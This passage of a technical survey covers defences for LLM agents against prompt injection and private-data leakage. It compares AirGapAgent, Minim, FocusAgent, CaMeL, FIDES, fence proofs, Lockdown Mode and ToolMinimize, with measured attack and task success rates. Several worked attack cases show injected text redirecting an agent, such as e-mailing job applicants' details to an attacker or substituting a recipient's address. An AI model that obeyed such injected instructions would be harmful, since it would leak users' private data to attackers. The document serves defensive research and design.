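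Their defence splits the work between two models. The first, called the minimiser, selects the data that the task needs. The second talks to the outsider and has only the selected data. The design depends on a distinction between two kinds of context:

- **Full context:** the user's task *t* and the outsider's question *q*.
- **Base context:** the user's task *t* and the user's data *U*, without the question.

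The minimiser *M* works from the base context alone, and the conversational model *A* then answers using what the minimiser selected:

**answer = *A*(*q*, *t*, *M*(*t*, *U*))**

The outsider's question, *q*, doesn't appear inside *M*, so it can't influence the selection. A successful attack on the conversational model can then extract only the selected data.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this with invented user profiles and tasks such as booking a table or answering a recruiter. Utility is the share of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly, and privacy is the share of inappropriate questions for which it withheld the data. These are the results for the model Gemini Ultra on multiple-choice questions:

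| | Utility, no attack | Privacy, no attack | Utility, attack | Privacy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all the data | 98.9% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% |

Without an attack, AirGapAgent's minimiser improved privacy by less than 3 percentage points and reduced utility by 10 points. It helped much more under attack, when the single model disclosed more than half of the data it should have withheld. With GPT-4, privacy under attack was 31.4% for the single model and 86.8% for AirGapAgent.

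These figures come from an easier set of questions about 20 kinds of personal data. On the full set, which covered 26 kinds and used open-ended questions, AirGapAgent with Gemini Ultra scored 84.2% for privacy under attack. Gemini Ultra also produced the labels for which data was appropriate to share, which probably raised its scores. Some labels were odd, such as one that allowed a recruiter to learn the user's holiday preferences.

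The minimiser needs to know the specific task. When the researchers told it only the general area, such as health care or recommendations, average privacy without an attack fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. Removed data can also be easy to guess from what remains. For example, an e-mail address often reveals a person's name and sometimes their gender. Under attack, the minimiser left out the user's gender in 73% of the cases where it should have, but the conversational model declined to state it in only 39%.

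Sometimes an outsider has a good reason to ask for something the minimiser left out. A doctor's office, for example, might need to know about the user's exercise habits, which the original request didn't mention. The system can then pass the question to the user, who may approve sharing that one item. The utility scores count a missing item as a failure, so a user who answered such requests could recover some of the lost 10 points.

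AirGapAgent limits the private data that the conversational model sees, but the model still reads the outsider's whole untrusted message. It also assumes that the user's own data is trustworthy, which is true of a profile the user filled in but not of a mailbox, where the minimiser can read an injection before it has selected anything.

#### Minim

*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate websites and apps. These agents often work from an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, links and text on the screen, originally meant for screen readers. The tree may include a notification with a login code while the agent is replying to an unrelated e-mail.

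Minim runs on the user's device and filters the tree before it goes to the remote model. A small neural network gives each element a score from 0 to 10 for sensitivity (*s*) and another for how necessary it is to the task (*n*). Fixed rules then decide what happens to the element:

1. If *n* is below 1, Minim removes it.
2. If *n* is at least 1 and *s* is at least 5, Minim keeps the element but replaces its sensitive content with a placeholder.
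3. Otherwise, Minim keeps it unchanged.

In training, Yu and colleagues multiplied each error in the necessity score by a weight:

**weight = 1 + (*s*/10) × (1 − *n*/10)**

For a login code unrelated to the task, *s* is 10 and *n* is 0, so the weight is 2. If the task requires the code, *n* is 10 and the weight is 1, so an error counts half as much. Training therefore puts the most weight on avoiding errors with sensitive data that the task doesn't need.

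The test used 662 pairs of pages and tasks from a shop, Reddit and Gmail, with invented secrets added to the pages. For comparison, seven language models scored the same elements from written instructions. Leakage here means the unneeded sensitive content that remained after filtering, as a proportion of what the whole page would have exposed.

| | Elements kept | Leakage | Needed elements kept | Needed buttons and other controls kept |
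|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minim | 12.0% | 0.101 | 94.9% | 99.3% |
| Seven prompted models | 25.8–34.5% | 0.194–0.312 | 95.1–96.6% | 98.5–99.6% |

Minim leaked about half as much as the best prompted model while keeping nearly as many of the needed elements. Most elements in a tree are layout containers and repeated labels, and about 86% of the elements in the training data were irrelevant to the task, so the 12% is less drastic than it sounds. Leakage was highest on Reddit, at 13.5% compared with less than 2% for Gmail and the shop, probably because private details there are harder to distinguish from public discussion.

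The usefulness figures measure the share of needed elements kept, not the share of tasks completed. An agent that loses one needed element in twenty may still finish its task, or it may fail if the missing element contains the answer. Filtering kept 91.6% of the needed elements in tasks that involved finding information, the lowest share, and all of them in tasks such as adding an item to a basket.

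Yu and colleagues designed Minim to protect users from a remote service that collects unnecessary data, and they excluded prompt injection from their threat model. Minim would remove many comments from strangers along with other irrelevant elements, but they didn't measure how this affects attacks. Its network can't obey an instruction as a language model might, but an attacker might be able to word an injection so that the network scores it as necessary.

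#### How much personal data a model can do without

A filter can remove more if the model still answers well when details are missing. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) measured this for nine models in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, using prompts that contained personal information. They could delete each detail, generalize it (from "New York" to "a city in the U.S.", for example), or keep it. For each prompt, they started with the most heavily censored version and restored details step by step until the model's answer was good enough.

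More capable models tolerated the removal of more personal details. On open-ended prompts, GPT-5 needed only 5.7% of these details unchanged and tolerated the outright deletion of 85.7%. The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 69.7% unchanged and tolerated the deletion of only 19.3%.

The study concerns data that users send to models, not agents under attack. Its search isn't a practical filter for an agent, because it judges each shortened prompt by comparing the result with the answer to the full prompt or with a known correct answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to decide in one step which details a prompt needed, the models usually kept more than necessary, often replacing a detail with a general description when they could have deleted it. A capable model may therefore work well with little data but still judge poorly how little it needs, which is a problem for designs that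 rely on a model to minimise data.

#### When the filter removes a needed field

In the delivery example, the parcel's status might be "held at depot", with the reason recorded only in the staff notes. The agent could then report the delay but not explain it. Giving it the notes would expose it again to free text and unrelated private details. A better fix is for the shop to record the reason as a code from a fixed list and add that field to the query.

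A filter should also indicate when it has removed something. If an agent booking a restaurant receives a profile with a blank allergy field, it may tell the restaurant that the user has no allergies. A marker such as "withheld for this task" lets the agent ask for the information, although it may still look for the data elsewhere or invent it.

Strict filters can make an agent almost useless. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested filters on the data agents send in tool calls rather than the data they read, but the difficulty is the same. The strictest filter exposed slightly less private data than ToolMinimize's own, but agents using it completed only 3% of tasks, compared with 100% with ToolMinimize's filter. Most of the private data that ToolMinimize's filter still exposed was needed for the task, such as passengers' names for a flight booking.

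#### When the sensitive field is the needed one

For some tasks, an agent needs to know that a sensitive field exists but not what it contains. To log in, for example, it has to find the password box, but other software can fill it in. Minim's placeholders make this possible. When Yu and colleagues had Minim delete sensitive elements instead of replacing them with placeholders, it kept 90.5% of the needed elements, down from 94.9%, and leakage barely changed (0.099 compared with 0.101).

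Leakage was bound to change little, because the measure excludes sensitive data that the task needs. The test therefore shows the harm of deleting such fields better than the benefit of hiding their contents. The usefulness measure has a related weakness, since it counts an element as kept even when a placeholder has replaced its value. For example, one task was to extract a login code, which an agent can't do from a placeholder.

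If a user asks for their account balance or the dose of a medicine, the model normally has to read that private value to answer. The filter can still remove the other accounts and prescriptions, but the value needs some other protection, such as a block on the agent's outbound channels.

### Filters that reduce untrusted text

#### Token limits

Google advises developers of browser agents that use WebMCP, a way for websites to offer tools to such agents, to limit the number of tokens in each response the agent receives and reject any response that exceeds the limit (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The limit reduces exposure to injections and keeps very long responses from pushing other information out of the context or making the model reason less well.

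Ordinary code can enforce a limit on the number of tokens in a response, so injected instructions can't override it. Rejecting a response that is too long is safer than truncating it, because truncation could keep an injection at the beginning and remove an important fact at the end.

A token limit restricts only how much text the agent reads, so short malicious instructions and secrets can still get through. An instruction to forward the latest e-mail takes about a dozen tokens, and a password takes fewer. Anyone who can comment on a page might also be able to stop the agent from reading it by posting a comment long enough to exceed the limit. The agent would then need another way to get the information, such as a narrower query or one page of results at a time.

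Chrome's advice includes no figure for the limit. A single limit for all tools has to be high enough for the longest legitimate response, so a separate limit for each tool can be much stricter. The delivery tool's three fields might take 60 tokens. With a limit of 100 tokens, software would reject a response if someone had written a long message in the address field.

#### Fixed rules and trained filters

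*SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a filter that uses rules instead of a model to remove suspicious text. It deletes passages that imitate a message from the user or the system, passages that address the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. Injected text can't override the rules, but an attacker may be able to word an injection so that none of them applies. One rule looks for the template that the benchmark uses for its injections, so blocking those injections would be weak evidence that the filter can block others. The rules can also delete true information, such as a supplier's notice that it has changed banks.

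*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) instead trains a model to delete injected instructions and copy everything else unchanged. Early versions sometimes deleted the injection but replaced the harmless data after it with made-up text, so the researchers changed the training examples to prevent this. DataFilter doesn't reduce the private data an agent sees, because it is designed to pass on harmless text, including details such as card numbers.

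A third design extracts specific data instead of looking for attacks. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), a model specifies what data a tool call should return, in what format, and within what limits. A model then extracts only that data from the result. This can reduce how much private data and untrusted text reaches the agent. It protects best when the expected answer has a strict format, because ordinary code can then check that a value is, for example, a date. If the agent expects a summary of a complaint, an injection can pass as part of the summary.

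#### When the filter is a model that reads untrusted text

An injection can also manipulate a model that filters untrusted text, and the harm depends partly on what that model can output. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) numbers the lines of a web page's accessibility tree and has a small language model choose the lines relevant to the next step. Software deletes the rest. The filter returns line numbers, so it can't add text or call a tool. A manipulated filter can still pass the injection on to the agent or remove something the agent needs.

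The filter usually removed at least half of the page. On a set of office tasks without attacks, an agent using GPT-4.1 completed 53.6% of tasks with the full page and 51.5% to 53.2% when a GPT model filtered it. With simpler filters, which matched words or meanings against the task, the agent completed as few as 42.4% when they removed a similar amount. These filters tended to drop parts of the page that the agent needed but the task didn't mention.

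Kerboua and colleagues then tested attacks on 114 tasks from a copy of Reddit. Some attacks told the agent to visit another address, through a banner or a pop-up. Others gave it a new goal similar to the user's. The filtered agent also had a warning about attacks in its instructions. These are the results with GPT-4.1, which completed 51.8% of the tasks without an attack, with or without the filter:

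| Attack | Attack success, full page | Attack success, filtered | Tasks completed, full page | Tasks completed, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 32.4% | 0.9% | 34.8% | 42.1% |
| Pop-up | 90.4% | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Similar goal | 66.4% | 0.9% | 5.3% | 47.4% |

The warning doesn't account for most of this improvement. With the warning but no filter, the attack success rate was still 32.1% for banners, 73.4% for pop-ups and 44.7% for similar goals. With the filter, the few banner attacks that succeeded were on pages that contained little except the attack, such as an error page or an opened image.

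These attacks targeted the agent, so the low rates may not hold against an attacker who targets the filter instead, for example by claiming that certain lines are essential to the task.

The pop-up result also shows that a filter can keep the agent from doing its task when the injection is in an element the agent needs, and a better model wouldn't fix this. The pop-up covered the page, so the agent had to close it before doing anything else, but the close button's text contained the injection. The filter removed the button, which stopped the attack but left the agent stuck behind the pop-up. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the warning alone stopped every pop-up attack and let the agent complete 20.2% of tasks. Adding the filter reduced task completion to 1.8%.

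Kerboua and colleagues suggest removing the injected text from such an element but keeping the element itself. For example, software could replace the attacker's wording on a button with the label "close". This works because the agent only needs to click the button. It doesn't work when a user asks what a stranger's message says, because the agent has to read the message to answer.

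## Protecting data when a task needs both private and untrusted content

A traveller might ask an agent to answer an airline's e-mail with the details the airline requested. The agent has to read the e-mail, which an attacker could have written, read the traveller's private records, and send a reply. Limiting what the agent reads can keep the rest of the mailbox out of its context, but this task still needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

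When a task needs both private and untrusted content, the strictest option is to keep the two apart so that no model reads both. If one model must read both, software can track where each piece of data came from and block it from being sent to the wrong person. The loosest option is to let the agent read both and restrict only what it can send out.

### Separating the two kinds of reading

In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models, a design he calls the dual LLM pattern in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools and no private data. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never sees the untrusted text. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a named variable. Without reading that variable, the privileged model can tell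 the software to display or send its contents.

When the planner needs the answer to choose the next step, software can restrict the answer to a fixed type. For the airline's message, the quarantined model could pick one item from a short list, such as "flight date", "booking reference" or "passport number". Ordinary code would look up that item in the traveller's records and put it into a standard reply, so no model would read both the message and the records.

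An injection can still make the quarantined model return a false value of the right type:

| Type of answer | Information it can carry | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | Reverse the answer |
| One of eight listed items | 3 bits | Pick the wrong item |
| A date in the coming year | About 8.5 bits | Give a false date |
| An e-mail address | Dozens of characters | Substitute the attacker's address |
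| Free text | No fixed limit | State something false or pass on another instruction |

If a fake airline's message makes the model answer "passport number", a type check will still accept that answer. The list should therefore contain only items the traveller would willingly give this sender. The design also can't handle open questions, such as why the traveller wants to change flights.

#### One task in CaMeL

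*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that builds on the dual LLM pattern by adding checks on where data goes. In one example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have edited.

1. **Planning.** The privileged model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

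```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

2. **Reading.** CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. It gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns the document's name and Bob's address.
3. **Tagging.** The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The address came from the notes, so its tag marks it as untrusted.
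4. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the owner's policy and allows or refuses the call.

Because the privileged model finished writing this program before the notes were opened, an injection in the notes can't add a step, but it can change the values the program handles. In the plain dual LLM pattern, an attacker could replace Bob's address with his own and receive the document. CaMeL would identify the address as untrusted and, under a policy that permits only known recipients, ask the user before sending.

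The attacker could also change the document's name. A policy that checks who is allowed to read each file would then stop CaMeL from sending Bob a file he isn't allowed to see, but if he is allowed to read both files, he would get the wrong one.

The design therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add tool calls to the plan and that data can't go anywhere the policy forbids. Both guarantees assume that the interpreter works correctly, that every tool call goes through it, and that the user's request contains no injected text. The second also depends on accurate tags and a sound policy. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must write and maintain the policies. Willison is wary of any design that needs end users to think about security policies, because he still finds them hard after two decades in the field.

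*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reproduces a plan of this kind in a formal language. In that version, an injected instruction can't change the e-mail's subject or body, and the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it. The mark doesn't indicate whether the address is correct, so a policy or a person still has to decide whether to use it.

Agents complete somewhat fewer tasks with CaMeL. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent work, while an undefended system solved 84%.

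#### CaMeL among the design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent on the principle that once it has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an injection can still affect |
|---|---|---|
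| **Action-selector** | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| **Plan-then-execute** | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted text | What those calls contain, such as the body of an e-mail |
| **Map-reduce** | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for that document |
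| **Dual LLM** | A quarantined model reads and a privileged model acts | The quarantined model's answers |
| **Code-then-execute** | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values the program handles |
| **Context-minimisation** | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The action chosen before the removal |

CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. Its tags and policies matter because the pattern alone doesn't stop an injection from changing what an e-mail contains.

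One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues resembles the airline task. In it, a user asks an assistant to reply to an e-mail with the information its sender wants, using the user's recent mail. They argue that fixing the plan in advance would make this assistant only slightly less useful, since a stranger's text should rarely decide which actions it takes. But a hidden injection could still make it search for extra private information and conceal that information in the reply, for example in invisible characters.

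Using a quarantined model to draft the reply doesn't solve this. The model needs both the private information and the stranger's message to write the draft, so it no longer fits the strict definition of a quarantined model. It can't call a tool, but the privileged model will send its draft without reading it. These arguments are based on the designs, and the case study doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

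#### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent delegates work to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows that an attack can succeed in such a system even when every agent runs CaMeL.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetches the details, which include an injected instruction to e-mail them to an outside address. The coordinating agent stores the result in a variable, so the instruction never reaches its planner. It then pastes a summary into its request to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treats the entire request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the injected instruction and adds a step that e-mails the applicants' details to the attacker.

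The coordinating agent's request had turned untrusted data into a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption, any system of two or more agents loses the guarantee about tool calls if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner reads only the instructions.

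In tests of five models on a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. None of the agents had policies on where data could go, so these rates reflect only the protection of the plan. Multi-CaMeL also lowered task success, though by less in more capable models.

### Tracking what the agent has read

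Keeping private and untrusted material separate is awkward when the reply itself must combine them. Information-flow control handles this by labelling data and computing new labels whenever data is combined. Costa, Köpf and colleagues apply it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

FIDES uses two labels. One lists who may read the data, and combined data may go only to people who appear on every input's list. The other records whether the data is trusted, and combined data is untrusted if any input was. In symbols, if *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*:

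***R*(*x* combined with *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)**

Suppose the traveller keeps her passport number in a note that only she may read. The airline's message has two permitted readers, the traveller and the airline. The agent uses both to draft a reply:

| | Permitted readers | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's note | Traveller | Yes |
| The airline's message | Traveller, airline | No |
| The draft reply | Traveller | No |

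The set {traveller} ∩ {traveller, airline} contains only the traveller, so the airline isn't a permitted reader. When the agent tries to send the draft to the airline, the software blocks it without having to detect whether the message contained an injection.

A second rule, based on trust, would also block this call. It allows a consequential action only if the call and everything in it derive from trusted data, and the draft derives partly from the airline's untrusted message. Software can apply either rule alone. The readers' rule doesn't stop a hijack, but it limits where data can go afterwards. The trust rule allows private data to be sent if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user meant to send it.

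The refusal protects the passport number from a fake airline, but it also blocks a real airline that needs the number. The software can't distinguish the two cases because the labels are the same in both. If the airline is real, the traveller could add it to the note's permitted readers or approve the reply herself.

#### Keeping labels from spreading

In a simple labelled agent, one untrusted message makes the whole context untrusted, and every later step inherits that label. FIDES avoids this by checking each field a tool returns. If a field has a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner still sees the other fields.

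The planner can ask a quarantined model about a hidden field. FIDES can include the answer's type in its label, so an owner can let an untrusted yes or no influence an action while forbidding untrusted free text. For example, the planner needs only one yes-or-no answer to check three e-mails for a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar without reading it, though the meeting's date could still be false.

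#### What FIDES prevents and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one of the benchmark's stronger attacks. They compared it with a basic agent, running each with and without checks on the labels. The attack column gives the number of successful attacks after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The other columns show the tasks completed when there was no attack.

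| | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack against both agents, so FIDES's advantage is that it completes more tasks with the checks on. Its completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's on average, and 16 points higher with o1, a stronger reasoning model that handled the variables better.

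The finding of zero successful attacks depends partly on how the data was labelled. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's injections targeted it, so no attack in the test could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. An agent's owner has no list of the fields attackers will target. The manual review also didn't count a message as a successful attack if an injection had influenced it but the policy allowed it because it exposed nothing private.

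Many of the lost tasks failed because the labels worked as intended. In some banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the payment the user wanted. The right actions depend on what the agent reads in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

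Agents made this worse when they read more than they needed. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channels, but the agent listed all of them anyway. Because the list was untrusted, the agent lost permission to act after reading it. Reading only what the task requires therefore helps a labelled agent finish its work as well as protect its data.

Labels on whole tools need less preparation than labels on each field. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that labels each agent, tool and database in advance and records how information moves between them. Rules for particular paths then block a call, ask the user or let it through. Ji and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo and another benchmark, with task success similar to an unprotected agent's. They assume the tools come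 from a trusted supplier. One label for a whole mail tool also can't distinguish the traveller's note to herself from the airline's message, so the owner would have to choose between blocking too many replies and blocking too few.

#### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, meaning private data can't pass directly into a place where an outsider may see it. The proof doesn't cover timing or what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent accepts an invitation only when the traveller is free, the sender learns about her calendar from the acceptance, whatever the reply contains.

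FIDES depends on correct labels. For e-mail, it treats the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, although someone may have shared the message more widely. It checks labels before tool calls but by default treats answers to the user as harmless, so it could miss a leak like EchoLeak unless the owner applies the policy to answers too.

### Controlling what leaves

An owner who lets one model read both private and untrusted content without tracking it can still limit the agent's ability to send data out. The strictest limit blocks all sending once the agent has read anything untrusted.

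#### Revoking tools after an untrusted read

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) calls this restriction a fence and proves how much protection it gives. When the agent first reads untrusted content, software revokes every tool an injection could call and never restores any of them during that run.

Dongol's definition of security allows for agents that disclose some information on purpose. He compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing about private data from it that he couldn't also learn from the imaginary one. For example, an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting passes even if an injection makes it send the calendar, because an ordinary request would have worked too. It fails if an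 injection makes it include a password-reset code.

Every plan passes when a fence is in place. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof covers any model behaviour in which each injection triggers a single tool call and secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection. It assumes the attacker can see the contents and order of outgoing messages, but not their timing.

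An agent that handles private data has to lose its ability to send data out no later than its first read of untrusted content. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's e-mail, then a private record, and only then loses its sending tool. An injection in the e-mail can make the agent send the record before the tool is removed. Removing the tool between the two reads protects the record, but not private data that was already in the agent's memory when it read the e-mail.

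The proof also rests on seven assumptions about how the agent runs:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change a step.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the software that enforces the fence.
- That software approves each untrusted read before the content enters the context.
- A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't observe the agent's internal steps, including the display of an answer.
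- A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content, including its memory.
- The attacker can't write to any source that the plan treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts strangers' invitations doesn't qualify.

An agent whose browser bypasses the fence breaks the second assumption. The proof also requires a plan fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover agents that choose each tool call as they go. This excludes the ordinary agent loop and most current products built on it.

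In the airline task, a fence lets the agent read the message and draft a reply but not send it. Dongol points out that his definition doesn't account for this loss. Software that refused every call would count as perfectly secure, so an owner has to measure completed tasks separately.

#### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that uses fixed rules to restrict outbound channels across the product. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

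OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, gives these changes:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, which may be out of date |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Can't use the network |
| File downloads for analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |
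| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or write actions where these conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | Administrators decide |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change |

Many attacks send private text to the attacker through a web address. Cached browsing blocks this route because no live request leaves OpenAI's network when ChatGPT opens a cached page. With a personal account, the traveller could still upload her records and the airline's message, ask for a draft and send it herself.

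Lockdown Mode doesn't keep injections out of the context, so an instruction in an uploaded file can still produce a false answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that data can't get out. Apps are the main remaining risk in managed workspaces, where Lockdown Mode doesn't turn them all off. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling write actions, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result, which they couldn't do for a comment on a public page.

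Neither the announcement nor the help page gives an attack success rate or a task success rate. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of the design because it closes the outbound channel without relying on a model's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. A user can turn the mode off for a single chat, but that chat then has only the default protection.

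#### Approved destinations

A less drastic rule lets the agent send data only to destinations on a list. Chrome applies this kind of check to web addresses that its agent writes. For e-mail, the software can require the recipient's address to come from the user's request or contacts, not from a message the agent has read. FIDES can combine this rule with labels by requiring a trusted recipient while letting the message's text depend on untrusted sources.

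This works well for the task about Bob, because the user knows Bob and an attacker's address wouldn't be on the list. It helps much less with replies to strangers, because the reply goes to the sender, who may be the attacker. Verifying the sender's mail domain would expose only crude imitations, so the software also has to limit what the reply can contain.

#### Rewriting outgoing tool calls

*ToolMinimize* is software that edits an agent's tool calls before the tool receives them. In its example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at a named cancer hospital. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address, although the city would be enough.

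Agents often send tools private data that the tools don't need. Li and Xu, who built the software, gave three models 20 everyday tasks, and between 81% and 88% of the models' tool calls included such data. Explicit instructions to protect privacy lowered the range to between 36% and 76%.

ToolMinimize finds private items in the call, uses the tool's specification to work out which fields it needs, and then deletes, generalises, replaces or shortens the rest. It scores the exposure in each call by adding up, for every private item:

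**sensitivity × exposure × unneeded**

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside service with no data agreement. The last term is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. After ToolMinimize replaces them with "New York, NY", the score is 0.

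Across 307 calls from three models, the software lowered this score by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten call remained valid for its tool. But a valid call may not complete the task, since a forecast for the whole city might miss what the user wanted. The standard version found only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses, although an optional language-processing component raised that to 74%.

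ToolMinimize addresses careless over-sharing. Prompt injection is outside its scope, so it has no reported attack success rate. A hijacked agent could disguise data in a form the software doesn't recognise. The software also passes on whatever the tool needs, including a passport number in a field that requires one. For e-mail, it flags the fields for review, so a person still has to check the reply to the airline.

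#### Human approval

A person can make judgments that labels can't capture, such as whether this airline has a good reason to ask for a passport number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect approving drafts to be a small burden on a desktop computer but a much larger one on a voice assistant. They also warn that even a careful user can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Software can remove those characters before showing the draft, but a user can also overlook a secret in the visible text of a long paragraph.

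CaMeL asks the user whenever its policy can't settle a case, and Debenedetti and colleagues list as a limitation that users may approve these requests out of habit. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing e-mail when he was tired from jet lag. Progent's attack success rate of 0% with human review was therefore a best case, since reviewers who are tired or approve out of habit can miss attacks.

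Labels can make the prompts rarer and more informative. The software can ask the traveller only when a reply would send data to someone who isn't permitted to read it, and it can give the reason: "This reply contains your passport number, from a note only you can read."

The approval must also be limited to the exact text and recipient, so the agent can't use it to send anything else. Dongol describes an agent whose user approves a reply, which lets the agent use the sending tool once. An injection that takes effect after the approval can use that permission to send private data instead, and the software then blocks the reply the user approved.

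Even this version can leak a little information to an attacker who can see when messages arrive. An injection can make the agent try to send a private value before the planned reply. The software allows this only if the value happens to match the approved text, so a match makes the reply arrive a step early. The attacker learns from the timing whether the two were the same.

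## Testing what narrower reading costs in completed tasks

Limiting what an agent reads can block information it needs as well as text an attacker wrote. An owner can find out how often the agent loses needed information by running the same tasks with broad and narrow reading and comparing the results. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy, so most owners will have to build their own test.

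### A test procedure

1. **Collect tasks.** Take them from the agent's real work, including vague requests that don't say which data they need. Fill the accounts with made-up private values, so that software can recognise any value that gets out.
2. **Write down what each task needs.** Do this before any agent runs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, recorded the source, fields, time window and file format for each task, and asked of every item whether the task would fail without it. Items that only helped to confirm an answer didn't count as needed. In a company, they suggest, the people who own the workflow should set this scope together with a privacy reviewer or similar expert.
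3. **Run four combinations.** Use broad and narrow reading, each with and without an attack, and keep the model, the tools and the rest of the instructions the same. Some injections should sit where both settings will read them, such as in the airline's own e-mail. Others should sit where only broad reading would find them.
4. **Test the blocks separately.** A model that ignores an injection reveals nothing about the software behind it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gets around this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already obeyed.
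5. **Log every run.** Keep the tool results, the outgoing messages and the final state of the accounts.

The owner can then calculate these measures, each as a share of all runs in that combination:

| Measure | A run counts if |
|---|---|
| Task success | The end result is correct, not merely submitted |
| Unneeded reading | A tool result contained an item outside the task's scope |
| Disclosure | A private value reached someone not entitled to it |
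| Compliant success | The agent completed the task and disclosed nothing unauthorised |
| Attack success (attacked runs only) | The attacker achieved the goal |

Recording why a run failed also helps. *SPA* (2026) separates runs that reached the planned actions from those that stopped earlier, for example because a security rule rejected the plan. An owner can relax a rule that is too strict, but doing so won't help an agent that can't operate the website. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* includes delay among the effects worth measuring.

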